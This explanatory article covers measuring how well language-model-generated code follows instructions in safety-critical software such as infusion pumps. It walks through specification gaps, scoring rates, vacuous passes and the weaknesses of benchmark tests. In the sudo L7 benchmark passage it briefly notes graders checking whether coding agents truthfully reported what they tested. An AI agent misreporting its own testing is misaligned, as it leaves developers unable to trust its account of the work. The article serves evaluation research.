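# Checking that code written by a language model does what was asked: accuracy measurement in safety-critical software

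## What does it mean for generated code to carry out its instructions?

Generated code carries out its instructions when it does everything the person asked for, and nothing they ruled out, in every situation the request covers. A large language model is a program trained to continue text. Its very large body of training text includes a lot of source code, so it can write a working program from a description in ordinary English. But generated code can run without errors and still not do what was asked, which is hard to spot because the code usually looks competent.

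Fewer people now read the code that language models generate. In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, author of the programming handbook *Clean Code*, wrote that he had stopped reading the code his AI agents produced and relied on tests and other quality checks instead. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, notes that Martin has since backed away from part of this approach, and that human reading never caught every mistake. Cawley (2026), in *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, reports a study which found that checking had not kept pace with the shift to AI-generated code.

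### How a request becomes code

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the request, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the program is complete. The pick is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes it pick less likely ones more often. One different token early on can change the rest of the program, so sending the same request twice can produce two programs that behave differently.

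A coding agent runs a model in a loop. The model can output commands to open a file, change it or run a test, and the results are added to its input. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes agents that plan, write code, run tests and revise, often with no person involved. The loop removes many obvious errors, since the model can try again when its code crashes. It helps less when the model has misunderstood the request, because tests written by the same model are likely to reflect the same misunderstanding.

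Lahiri gives the example of the instruction "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which leaves 1, 3, 4. A model typically writes code that does the first. A programmer would know from the job at hand which one the customer meant, or would ask. The model's choice comes from patterns in its training data, and a user who wanted the second result gets a tidy function that returns the first.

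### A pump with five instructions

An infusion pump delivers fluid, often a drug, into a patient at a controlled rate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes that software holds the rate steady, runs the user interface and performs key safety functions, and that a modern pump may contain more than 100,000 lines of code. Firms carried out 87 pump recalls from 2005 through 2009, and by the time FDA announced a safety initiative in 2010, reports of pump problems had included more than 500 deaths. Software defects, including failed safety alarms, were one of the most common types of reported problem.

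Suppose an engineer asks a model for one small routine in such a pump, with five instructions:

1. Convert the ordered dose to a flow rate.
2. Refuse any rate above a hard limit.
3. Stop when air is detected in the line.
4. Sound an alarm within five seconds of a blockage.
5. Log every rate change.

An *instruction* here is one separately checkable thing that the code must do, avoid or respect. Research papers also call it a constraint, a rule or a requirement. The *specification* is the full written statement of what the code must do, in ordinary language or in logic. Real pump specifications are mostly trade secrets, but Kansas State University's *Open Patient-Controlled Analgesia Infusion Pump System Requirements* (2020) is a public one written for research and teaching. It describes a pump that gives pain relief at the press of a button, and it includes close counterparts to several of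 the five instructions: the pump must reject a prescription beyond the hard limit for the drug, halt on air or a blockage, and keep a log of its actions.

### From intention to behaviour

Several steps separate what an engineer wants a medical device to do from what happens to the patient. Someone writes down what is wanted as instructions. A person or a model then turns those instructions into a specification precise enough to check code against. A model writes code to match the specification, and the code runs on a device in a ward, with whatever inputs arrive. An error can enter at any of these steps and usually persists through the later ones.

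People leave things out when they write instructions. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, give the example of a request to create a file at a given location. The request doesn't specify the file's contents, its owner or who may read it. The user probably has some of this in mind and takes the rest for granted. Similarly, the five pump instructions require an alarm when the line is blocked but leave out that the pump should also stop.

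An instruction can be made precise in more than one way. The five seconds in "within five seconds of a blockage" could start when the tube kinks or when the pressure sensor registers the blockage. Kansas State University sets its alarm for a blockage on the patient's side to go off above 10 pounds per square inch, and the pressure may take a while to build. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, measured how often such choices arise. They had a model translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic several times, then used a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can all be true at once, to test whether the versions meant the same thing. For 12 of the 64 requirements, the versions differed in meaning. When the requirement was a permitted temperature range of 33 °C to 40 °C, one version excluded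 both end points, another included both, and a third allowed 40 °C but not 33 °C.

Careful people make mistakes here too. The Kansas State requirements give two deadlines for the alarm that warns when a patient-requested dose flows too fast. The description of the emergency sets the deadline at ten seconds of excess flow, but the numbered requirement allows a minute. A programmer or model working only from the numbered requirement would build an alarm that comes fifty seconds later than the description requires.

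Councilman and colleagues asked models for scripts in Ansible, a language for configuring servers. One task was to set a named system variable permanently. The correct script searches a settings file for the line that begins with the variable's name and an equals sign. Some generated scripts left the equals sign out of the search, so a script meant to change `key` could also overwrite `keys`, a variable nobody had asked it to change.

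A device can behave wrongly even when its code is correct. The FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps lists causes for an alarm that never sounds, including a failed sensor, a wrongly set threshold and a broken speaker. Testing for these comes late because, as the FDA observes elsewhere, it is very difficult to try pump software under real conditions before a finished prototype exists.

Councilman and colleagues describe the central problem using sets. Let *U* be the set of all programs the user would accept, and *S* the set of all programs that satisfy the specification. A program *p* is correct if and only if it belongs to *U*. A tool can test whether *p* belongs to *S*, but not whether it belongs to *U*, because *U* exists only in the user's mind. If the specification describes what the user wants accurately but incompletely, then *U* lies inside *S*, so every acceptable program passes,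 along with some unacceptable ones that go wrong on a point the specification omits. If the specification is also mistaken, the check can reject good programs as well as accept bad ones.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish *verification* from *validation*. Verification is checking whether the code meets the specification, that is, whether *p* belongs to *S*. Validation is checking whether meeting the specification gives people what they need. Suppose a pump routine sounds its alarm three seconds into a blockage but keeps pushing against the blocked tube. It satisfies the fourth instruction and would pass verification against all five. It should fail validation, because any nurse or pump engineer who thought about the case would want the pump to stop.

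Verification has many methods, which Lahiri sorts by how many inputs they cover: a test tries the code on finitely many, a runtime check examines each execution as it happens, and a proof covers every input that a specification in logic allows. Validation has far fewer methods. Lahiri argues that only the user has the authority to say whether a specification is right. Tools can show the user revealing cases, but the user still has to say which outcome they wanted, so stronger verification can't make up for a bad specification. Hall and Eiers warn that verification can succeed while checking the wrong specification, and a successful proof may then make people more confident than they should be. In the 2014 guidance, FDA judged that better verification and validation together might have avoided many of the injuries linked to pumps.

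### Four instructions out of five

A model might return a routine like this for the pump request. The surrounding system calls `every_second` once a second with the latest sensor readings.

```python
HARD_LIMIT = 10.0                       # mL per hour

class Infusion:
    def __init__(self, pump, alarm, log):
        self.pump, self.alarm, self.log = pump, alarm, log
        self.rate = 0.0
        self.blocked_count = 0

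    def change_rate(self, new_rate):
        self.pump.set_rate(new_rate)
        if new_rate != self.rate:
            self.log.write(self.rate, new_rate)
            self.rate = new_rate

    def start(self, dose_mg_per_h, mg_per_ml):
        rate = dose_mg_per_h / mg_per_ml
        if rate > HARD_LIMIT:
            raise ValueError("Rate above hard limit")
        self.change_rate(rate)

    def every_second(self, air, blocked):
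        if air:
            self.change_rate(0.0)
        self.blocked_count = self.blocked_count + 1 if blocked else 0
        if self.blocked_count >= 10:    # ignore brief pressure spikes
            self.alarm.sound()
```

The code correctly converts an order of 6 mg per hour, with the drug at 2 mg per millilitre, to 3 mL per hour. It rejects any rate above the limit, stops the pump when there is air, and logs that stop and every other change of rate. The fault is in the second-to-last line, where the code waits for ten blocked readings in a row to avoid false alarms from brief pressure spikes. That aim is sensible, but the tenth reading arrives nine to ten seconds after the sensor begins to register the blockage, and the instruction allowed only five seconds.

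The program starts, the pump runs, and the alarm goes off, so nothing on the screen would reveal the mistake. This is a *silent failure*, which is code that runs without error but gives a wrong result. Replacing the 10 with a 4 would fix it.

Whether anyone finds the fault depends on the *checker*, meaning any test, proof tool, script, model or person that accepts or rejects the code. A test might simulate a thirty-second blockage and then check whether the alarm is sounding. The alarm is sounding, so the test passes. This is a *false acceptance*, which happens when a checker passes code that is wrong. The test misses the fault because of its *test oracle*, which is whatever decides whether an output is right. An oracle may be an expected value (3 mL per hour, in the conversion above), a second program known to be reliable, or a person's judgement. In the blockage test the oracle was "the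 alarm is on after thirty seconds", which leaves out the deadline. An oracle that compared the time of the first blocked reading with the time of the alarm would have rejected the code.

Hospital pumps have failed in this quiet way. A soft limit is a dose threshold that a clinician may override after a warning. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) covers 13,613 pumps that could, under certain conditions, begin delivery without showing that warning. FDA attributed the fault to a software design change, and nothing in the record suggests that AI was involved. Another recall from the same year involved both a quiet fault and an obvious one. AABB's *Class I Recall Issued for Fresenius Kabi Ivenix Large Volume Pump Software* (2026), a notice from an association for blood banking and transfusion, reports that the pump could display the wrong battery level after long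 use on battery power. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that the interface could also freeze and set off an alarm if a clinician typed a rate with two leading zeros and then pressed "back" or "OK". A nurse would notice the frozen screen at once, but could easily trust the wrong battery reading.

### Why one missed hazard outweighs a good average

Software is safety-critical when a fault in it can injure or kill. *Generating Automotive Code* (2025) requires such software to behave predictably and provably under all conditions, so an average score is a poor guide. Seemann considers an error benign if someone can put it right afterwards; a shop can refund a wrong discount, but nobody can take back an overdose. Averages also hide rare events. On a day with one blockage, the routine above behaves correctly for more than 99.99% of the seconds it runs, yet its alarm is late for every lasting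 blockage. Safety standards therefore limit how often a dangerous failure may occur, and the FDA holds that any software error in a pump should be "a highly unusual event". Counting the instructions a program follows also treats them all alike. A version of the routine that met the alarm deadline but dropped the hard limit would also score four out of five, although Kansas State University rates the potential harm behind a blockage alarm as discomfort, behind an air alarm as minor injury, and behind an over-infusion alarm as death.

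## How is the share of instructions carried out counted?

The pump routine met four of its five instructions, or 80%. Researchers compute the same kind of figure over thousands of generated programs. The *instruction delivery rate* is the share of applicable instructions that the generated code satisfies. Papers report it under different names, such as soft satisfaction rate, rule-level accuracy or compliance rate. They also average it in different ways, so comparing two published rates requires knowing how each was calculated.

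### From a request to a set of verdicts

Most teams follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Split the request into atomic instructions, each of which the code either meets or misses.
2. Decide which of them apply to the program or test run.
3. Attach a check to each one.
4. Record pass, fail or not applicable.
5. Combine the verdicts into a rate.

Splitting a request into separate instructions takes judgement. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) presents a set of 1,000 Python tasks with an average of seven instructions each. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, picked out the requirements already in each request, proposed others that a developer might want, and removed vague or redundant ones, with people checking part of the work. The researchers then wrote the remaining instructions back into the request, so the models under test saw all of them. For a small web service that manages an inventory,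 the final list included a rule that every reply use JSON. It left out a request for comments in the code, because the researchers couldn't check this objectively across all tasks. The share can therefore exclude instructions that are hard to check.

The rate also depends on how finely the request is split. One of the paper's examples is a request for a service that registers new users. The generated code runs, but it accepts any email address and password and stores the passwords in plain text. Gunnu and colleagues list four requirements, of which the code meets two, or 50%. But the request also asks for a reply containing the new user's ID and a particular error for duplicate accounts, and the code provides neither. Adding those two, and counting the email check and the minimum password length as separate instructions, lowers the rate to two out of seven, or 29%.

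An instruction applies only when the situation it covers can arise. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 25 to 35 rules with each task, but each task could test only 10 to 27 of them. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, likewise scores a conditional criterion only when its condition arises. An hour of testing the pump without a blockage gives no evidence about whether the alarm meets its deadline, so the verdict for that hour should be "not applicable".

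Either a script or a language model can check whether code follows an instruction. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) introduces the MultiCodeIF test set and sorts coding instructions into 27 types. Scripts check 16 of them, such as whether a function returns a list. A language model judges the other 11, such as whether an algorithm's running time stays constant as the input grows. In Harness-IF, scripts alone decided only 13% of the verdicts. GPT-5.2 contributed to the rest, so the results also include its mistakes.

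Cases where a rule doesn't apply need a separate "not applicable" verdict. Huang and colleagues recorded 29,176 passes, 8,440 failures and 2,320 cases in which the rule had no opportunity to apply. The pass rate is 77.6% when those cases are left out. Counting them as passes would raise it to 78.9%, and counting them as failures would lower it to 73.1%. When one missing file caused many related rules to fail, the team kept the most severe failure and marked the others as having had no opportunity to apply, so that one omission wasn't counted many times.

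### Pooled, soft and strict rates

Suppose a model writes two programs. The first meets both of its instructions, and the second meets five of its ten. Pooling the instructions gives seven out of twelve, or 58%. Averaging the two programs' scores gives 75%, because each program then counts equally, however many instructions it had. The *strict satisfaction rate*, the share of tasks in which the code satisfies every instruction, is 50%.

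In the formulas below, *N* is the number of programs, *k*ᵢ is the number of instructions that apply to program *i*, and *s*ᵢ is how many of them it satisfies. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise.

| Rate | Formula | The two programs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Σ *s*ᵢ / Σ *k*ᵢ | 58% |
| Soft, averaged by program | (1/*N*) Σ (*s*ᵢ / *k*ᵢ) | 75% |
| Strict | (1/*N*) Σ [*s*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ] | 50% |
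| Combined with correctness | (1/*N*) Σ [*s*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ and program *i* is correct] | 50% if the first program works, otherwise 0% |

Huang and colleagues pool their verdicts, while Gunnu and colleagues average by program. Gunnu and colleagues also added the combined measure, which they call the C2A score, to cover code that respects every restriction placed on it but still computes the wrong answer. They call the strict rate CSR, for "constraint satisfaction rate", although the name suggests a soft rate. MultiCodeIF calls the strict rate HSR, for "hard satisfaction rate".

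A strict rate, which counts only programs that satisfy every instruction, falls quickly as the number of instructions grows. If a model satisfies each instruction with probability *p*, independently of the others, it satisfies all *k* of them with probability *p*ᵏ. With seven instructions and a 95% chance of satisfying each, the model satisfies all seven in about 70% of programs (0.95⁷). To satisfy all seven in 95% of programs, it would need to satisfy each one about 99.3% of the time.

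Gunnu and colleagues tested 14 models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken. These are five of them:

| Model | Soft rate | Strict rate | Strict and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 2B | 69.1% | 17.7% | 5.5% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.4% | 39.3% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.4% | 63.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 65.6% | 47.9% |
| o3-mini | 96.7% | 84.0% | 72.0% |

The paper's abstract says that strong models reach over 90% on the soft rate but only 39 to 66% on the strict one. The full results differ somewhat: six models had soft rates above 90%, and their strict rates ran from 59% to 84%. The model with the 39% strict rate, Granite 3.3 8B, had a soft rate of 82%. The gap is large in either case, and it widens further when programs must also be correct. Qwen3 8B satisfied every instruction in 64% of tasks, but GPT-4o-mini, which graded the programs without running any tests, judged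 more than half of those programs not fully correct. Instructions about security, privacy and optimisation were the hardest for the models to follow.

Assuming that instructions are independent underestimates the strict rate. At GPT-4o's soft rate, seven independent instructions would give a strict rate of about 58%, but the measured rate was 66%. Part of the difference comes from some tasks having fewer than seven instructions and others more, which raises the average. Misses also tend to cluster in the same programs. This clustering is clearer in MultiCodeIF, whose tasks start with one instruction about data structures and gain another at each level. GPT-4o's strict rate fell from 54.5% with one instruction to 18.8% with four. Its soft rate with four was 42.4%, which would give a strict rate of only 3% if the instructions were independent.

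Models follow instructions much better when told which ones they missed. On MultiCodeIF's single-instruction tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 63.0% to 83.4% over four rounds of feedback. The same checks were used for the feedback and the final score, so any mistake in a check would carry over into the result.

Newer models still complete parts of harder tasks far more often than whole tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used 100 change requests that experienced engineers wrote for real codebases, and gave partial credit for each part of the job. Four recent models (Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max and Gemini 3.8 Flash) earned between 32% and 40% of the credit on average, but full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 67.3%. The team chose tasks that were difficult for current models, so these scores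 are a poor guide to performance on everyday requests.

### When one instruction depends on another

Some instructions are worth little unless the code also satisfies another one. For example, the pump's hard limit of 10 mL per hour doesn't catch every miscalculated rate. An order of 1.5 mg per hour, with the drug at 5 mg per mL, should run at 0.3 mL per hour. If the code multiplied instead of dividing, it would set the pump to 7.5 mL per hour, which is 25 times too fast but still under the limit. The code would pass a check on the limit alone, because it does refuse any rate above 10 mL per hour.

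Yan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CodeIF*, proposed a measure for such cases. For each instruction they list the others it depends on, and it earns credit only if the code satisfies it and everything on its list. They call the result the rigorous satisfaction rate:

RSR = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/*k*ᵢ) Σⱼ ( *r*ᵢⱼ × Π *r*ᵢₘ )

Here *r*ᵢⱼ is 1 if program *i* satisfies instruction *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and the product Π runs over every instruction *m* that *j* depends on. If the pump routine failed only the conversion, it would satisfy four of its five instructions, for a soft rate of 80%. Its rigorous rate would be 60%, because the limit depends on the conversion and so isn't counted either.

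The rigorous rate treats dependencies quite differently from Harness-IF, which counts a single omission once and excludes the failures that follow from it. Huang and colleagues want to know how often an agent disregards a rule, so counting one lapse many times would mislead them. A patient would care more about which protections still work, and the rigorous rate is closer to measuring that. Its weak point is the list of dependencies. Yan and colleagues had language models write theirs, and a dependency missing from the list does not lower the score.

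Their other measure is the length of the longest unbroken run of satisfied instructions, divided by the number of instructions in the list. It is harder to defend when the order of the specification is arbitrary. The pump routine with the late alarm satisfies the first three instructions, fails the fourth and satisfies the fifth, so it scores three out of five. Moving the alarm instruction to the end of the list would raise the score to four out of five without any change to the code.

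The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Yan and colleagues used 1,200 tasks with about 13 instructions each, in four programming languages:

| Model | Soft | Rigorous | Longest run | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 76.4% | 71.2% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.7% | 69.2% | 65.2% | 44.4% |

DeepSeek-V3 satisfied more instructions overall, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet more often satisfied every instruction in a task. A developer who will review the code and fix what is missing has less to do with DeepSeek-V3. The strict rate, which counts only tasks where every instruction was satisfied, matters more if nobody will fix the code.

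### Rules the model would have followed anyway

A model can satisfy an instruction that had no effect on it. For example, if a developer asks for descriptive variable names, a model that would have written them anyway will pass, so the pass isn't evidence that the instruction changed the code. A high instruction delivery rate may therefore reflect easy requests.

Huang and colleagues tried to separate these cases. They reran tasks with a rule withheld, on nine model versions, and labelled the rule according to what at least five of the nine did unprompted. They put rules contrary to this default behaviour in a separate group. They then tested 12 models that were at or near the frontier in early to mid-2026, three times each on 60 tasks, and obtained 37,616 pass or fail verdicts. Accuracy over all rules ranged from 72.1% for StepFun 3.5 to 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. On rules contrary to the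 default, it ranged from 66.1% to 78.6%. Every model scored between 3.6 and 7.4 points lower on those rules than overall.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Only 44% of the verdicts in the against-default group use labels from the reruns. Most of the others use people's earlier judgements, and for 9% the origin of the label is unknown. But the gap also appears, at 13 points, among the verdicts that scripts settled without a model judge. The overall rates are less informative about everyday use, because the team kept tasks partly for how well they separated the models. A model's score on a single task also varied by about 16 points on average across the three rounds, which is more than the full spread between the 12 models. Any margin of error also has to account for the clustering of verdicts.

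Safety requirements often differ from usual practice, since that is a common reason for writing them down. Filtering out brief sensor spikes is ordinary good practice, but the pump's alarm was late because the code filtered too much to meet a five-second deadline. Averaging an instruction like that deadline with four that most programmers would follow without being told overstates how well the code follows instructions.

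Most of the failures in Harness-IF were omissions. Rules that demand an action or set a minimum accounted for 77% of the failures, and rules that forbid something or set a maximum accounted for 21%. This is mostly because the lists contained far more demands than prohibitions. The models broke the two kinds at similar rates, 24% for demands and 21% for prohibitions. A checker that only looks for forbidden behaviour would miss about three-quarters of the failures.

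### Standing instructions in real projects

The results so far come from tasks that researchers assembled. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, looked at what agents did in real software projects. Developers often leave a text file in a project, with a name such as AGENTS.md, that contains standing instructions for any coding agent working there. The team collected 621 versions of such files, together with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) from 268 projects with such files. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions, but the researchers could evaluate fewer than one in seven:

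| Requirement, added to those above it | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the files | 14,902 |
| Stated explicitly | 10,324 |
| Describes something an agent can do | 8,726 |
| Checkable from the changed files | 6,552 |
| Has an accepted check script | 4,123 |
| Has at least one relevant commit | 2,053 |

The instruction "run the linter" (a tool that looks for stylistic and simple programming errors) is clear, but the changed files don't show whether the agent ran it. Many other instructions had a working script, but no commit touched the right kind of file. The remaining 2,053 instructions aren't a random sample of what developers ask for. The loss was especially large for security, where the team could evaluate only 18 of 99 checkable instructions.

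For each remaining instruction, Voria and colleagues computed the share of relevant commits that complied with it. The average was 59.8%, but few instructions scored near that, because 54.4% were followed in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in only some. The extreme scores are partly due to the 540 instructions that had only one relevant commit and so could score only 0% or 100%. But 86% of the 819 instructions with at least five relevant commits also scored 0% or 100%. If agents had complied at random 60% of the time, fewer than 9% of instructions with five relevant commits would have had either score.

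If an agent follows each instruction either in every commit or in none, a developer can find the neglected instructions after a few commits and enforce them another way, for example with a script that rejects changes that violate them. An agent that forgot a different instruction each time would be much harder to manage.

But the check scripts may have produced part of the split. A language model wrote ten candidate scripts for each instruction, along with ten pairs of invented commits, one obeying the instruction and one breaking it. The team accepted a script if it handled at least two of the ten pairs correctly and another script succeeded on largely the same pairs. They set the bar this low because a stricter rule had left almost every instruction without a script in a pilot. One of the researchers read 94 accepted scripts and found that 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented their instruction.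 The most common fault was treating an example as the rule, such as requiring a file name that the instruction mentioned only as an illustration. A script with that fault can reject every commit, which makes it look as though agents never follow the instruction.

In the study, commits by GitHub Copilot complied with an average of 66.0% of their instructions, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for OpenAI Codex. The agents worked on different projects under different instructions, so the comparison doesn't show which would do best on the same job.

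### Passes with nothing to check

Scripts can also err in the other direction, by recording a pass when there was nothing relevant to check. This is called a *vacuous pass*. Voria and colleagues found that 2,569 of their 4,123 accepted scripts (62.3%) reported compliance, with no supporting evidence, for a commit that touched no relevant files. The scripts looked for a violation, found none, and returned a pass.

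It is an easy mistake to make. This check for the pump's alarm takes a list of delays, in seconds, between each blockage in a test run and the alarm that followed:

```python
def alarm_in_time(delays):
    for delay in delays:
        if delay > 5:
            return "fail"
    return "pass"
```

If the run contained no blockage, the list is empty, the loop never starts, and the function returns "pass", even if the pump has no alarm. Suppose an engineer runs 100 simulations, two of which include a blockage, and the alarm is late both times. This check reports 98 passes out of 100. The correct count is zero out of two, with 98 runs not applicable. Returning "not applicable" for an empty list, before the loop begins, fixes the error.

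To avoid counting irrelevant commits as compliant, Voria and colleagues ran each script only on commits that touched the same kinds of file as its invented examples. Any irrelevant commits that remained would still tend to count as compliant, which would raise the 59.8% figure. Scripts that wrongly treated examples as rules would lower it. Nobody has measured the size of either effect, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

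Vrdoljak and colleagues use a more direct safeguard. Before they accept a task, they run its checks on a known good solution, on the untouched codebase, and on a change that only adds a comment. Every check must pass on the good solution and fail on the other two, which exposes any check that passes when nobody has done the work. The same method would work for the pump. Testers could remove the alarm code and see whether the alarm check fails.

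Prohibitions need to be scored separately, because a program that does nothing satisfies all of them. For example, a pump that never starts can't exceed its hard limit. *DoGBench* therefore gives no credit for avoiding forbidden content and deducts points for including it.

### Weighting by harm

If all instructions have equal weight, a late blockage alarm lowers the pump routine's score as much as a missing hard limit. A simple remedy is to give more weight to instructions that are dangerous to break. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes a scale on which a nice-to-have criterion counts 1, an important one 2 and a must-have 3. Harness-IF stores similar weights for its rules, but its published rates don't use them.

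Suppose the dose conversion and the hard limit each get a weight of 3, because an error in either could cause an overdose. Stopping for air gets 2, and the blockage alarm and the log get 1 each. These weights roughly follow Kansas State University's ratings of the harms that the pump's alarms warn about. The weights add up to 10, so the routine with the late alarm now scores 90% and a routine without the hard limit scores 70%.

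That is an improvement, but a weighted average still lets small successes make up for a dangerous failure. If the specification gained 20 minor instructions with a weight of 1 each, and the routine without a hard limit met all of them, its score would rise from 70% to 90% without making the pump any safer. On a scale from 1 to 3, meeting any three nice-to-haves can offset missing a must-have. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists badly calibrated weights as a defect in a scoring scheme, but even well-chosen weights allow such offsetting.

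Vrdoljak and colleagues prevent it with two further kinds of rule. A *blocker* is an essential criterion that caps the score if the code fails it, for example at 60%. A *gate* reduces the score to zero. With *w*ⱼ as the weight of criterion *j* (the weights add up to 1), *c*ⱼ as its score between 0 and 1, and κ as the cap, a run scores:

- 0, if any gate fails
- the smaller of Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ and κ, if a blocker fails but no gate does
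- Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ otherwise

Here are the two faulty pump routines under each scheme, with the original five instructions:

| Scoring rule | Alarm too late | No hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 80% | 80% |
| Weighted by harm | 90% | 70% |
| Weighted, with the limit as a blocker (cap 60%) | 90% | 60% |
| Weighted, with the limit as a gate | 90% | 0% |
| Every instruction must pass | Fail | Fail |

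The strict rule in the last row is the safest for a list of five instructions, but it counts a misplaced comma in the log as seriously as an overdose. On a long specification, nearly every program would fail, and the result would no longer distinguish dangerous code from untidy code. A list of must-pass instructions limits the strict rule to the failures that matter most.

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) scores coding agents on 60 tasks with 1,287 criteria in total. Senior engineers wrote both and rated most of the criteria from "minor" up to "crux", meaning the point of the task. An attempt passes only if it fully meets all of its task's criteria in the top two grades, which contain 374 of the 1,287. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led with 52.2% of attempts passing, and 13 of the 19 models passed on fewer than one in five attempts. The engineers built each task around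 something a leading model had got wrong, so the benchmark is hard by design. More than half of the must-pass criteria concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent truthfully reported what it had tested.

Someone still has to decide what goes on the must-pass list, and the right choice depends on the device. On a pump that delivers pain relief, like Kansas State University's, a blockage mainly causes discomfort. If the pump delivers a drug that keeps a patient's blood pressure up, an interruption could be far more serious, so the alarm deadline would belong on the list. Heiner and colleagues' grader gives its verdicts without seeing the severity ratings, which are added afterwards, so the same verdicts can be scored again under a different list without repeating any tests.

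A must-pass list drawn only from the written instructions also misses whatever they leave out. The pump's five instructions don't rule out pushing against a blocked line, so a routine that keeps doing this could score 100% under every rule in the table. Heiner and colleagues address this by giving agents deliberately incomplete requests and having engineers write criteria for what a competent colleague would have noticed. About a quarter of their criteria cover plausible mistakes of this sort, such as breaking a neighbouring feature. The resulting pass rate measures engineering judgement as well as instruction-following, and it covers only the hazards an expert thought of beforehand.

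## What can be wrong with code that passes its tests?

Many of the verdicts used to calculate an instruction delivery rate come from tests, and tests can accept wrong code, as the thirty-second blockage test did with the late alarm. Tests also accept wrong code on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare coding models. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the passing solutions on five benchmarks, and the share that broke a requirement of the task ranged from 7.6% to 53.6%.

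### How hidden tests produce a score

The best-known coding benchmarks belong to the SWE-bench family. Each task gives a model a fault report from an open-source project and the project's code from before a programmer fixed the fault. The model returns a patch, a set of changes to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two groups of tests used to score it. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second group, the regression tests, passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything those tests cover. The model sees neither group, and its patch counts as correct only if every test passes.

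Hiding the tests makes it harder for a model to fit its code to them, but it doesn't make them thorough. The tests usually came with the original programmer's fix. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-ABS* that programmers write such tests to confirm one fix, not to separate every correct fix from every incorrect one. SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the original fix changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the projects' complete test suites on patches from three coding tools. Of the patches that had counted as correct, 7.8% failed a test that the developers had already written.

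### One success in five, or five out of five

Because a model's output is partly random, researchers often run it several times on each task. They then report one of two measures, which *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. In the table, *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

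| | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| If *p* is known and attempts are independent | 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ | *p*ᵏ |
| With *p* = 90% and *k* = 5 | 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999% | 0.9⁵ = 59.0% |
| Estimated from *c* successes in *n* attempts | 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) | C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) |

The same model can look almost perfect on one measure and unreliable on the other. The higher figure is the right one to use when someone can recognise the successful attempt and discard the rest. With pump code, this usually depends on the tests, which can't distinguish a wrong attempt that passes them from a right one. A device also needs many pieces of code to be correct at once. If a model writes five routines for a pump and each has an independent 90% chance of being correct, all five will be correct in only 59% of pumps.

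The estimates in the last row are the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts, out of the *n* made, that contain at least one success (pass@k) or only successes (pass^k). Ten attempts can form 252 groups of five. If nine of the ten succeed, every group contains a success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 100%. Only 126 groups avoid the one failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%. These estimates are rough when *n* is small. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials, which gives a pass^8 estimate of 2.2%. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time. Ten successes out of ten would give an estimate of 100%, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a perfect sample doesn't establish that the true probability is one.

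An average success rate across tasks isn't enough to calculate either measure. A model that averages 90% might succeed nine times in ten on every task, or it might always succeed on nine tasks in ten and never on the rest. In the second case, both measures equal 90% for any value of *k*. Researchers therefore compute both measures for each task and then average the results. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this with three trials per task and found that agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three between "at least one succeeds" and "all three succeed".

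Some published pass@k scores wrongly count test cases as attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives the example of one program that passes four of its ten tests and another that passes two of its five. The formula then gives them "pass@5" scores of 97.6% and 100%, although both programs are wrong and each was a single attempt.

### Why tests accept wrong code

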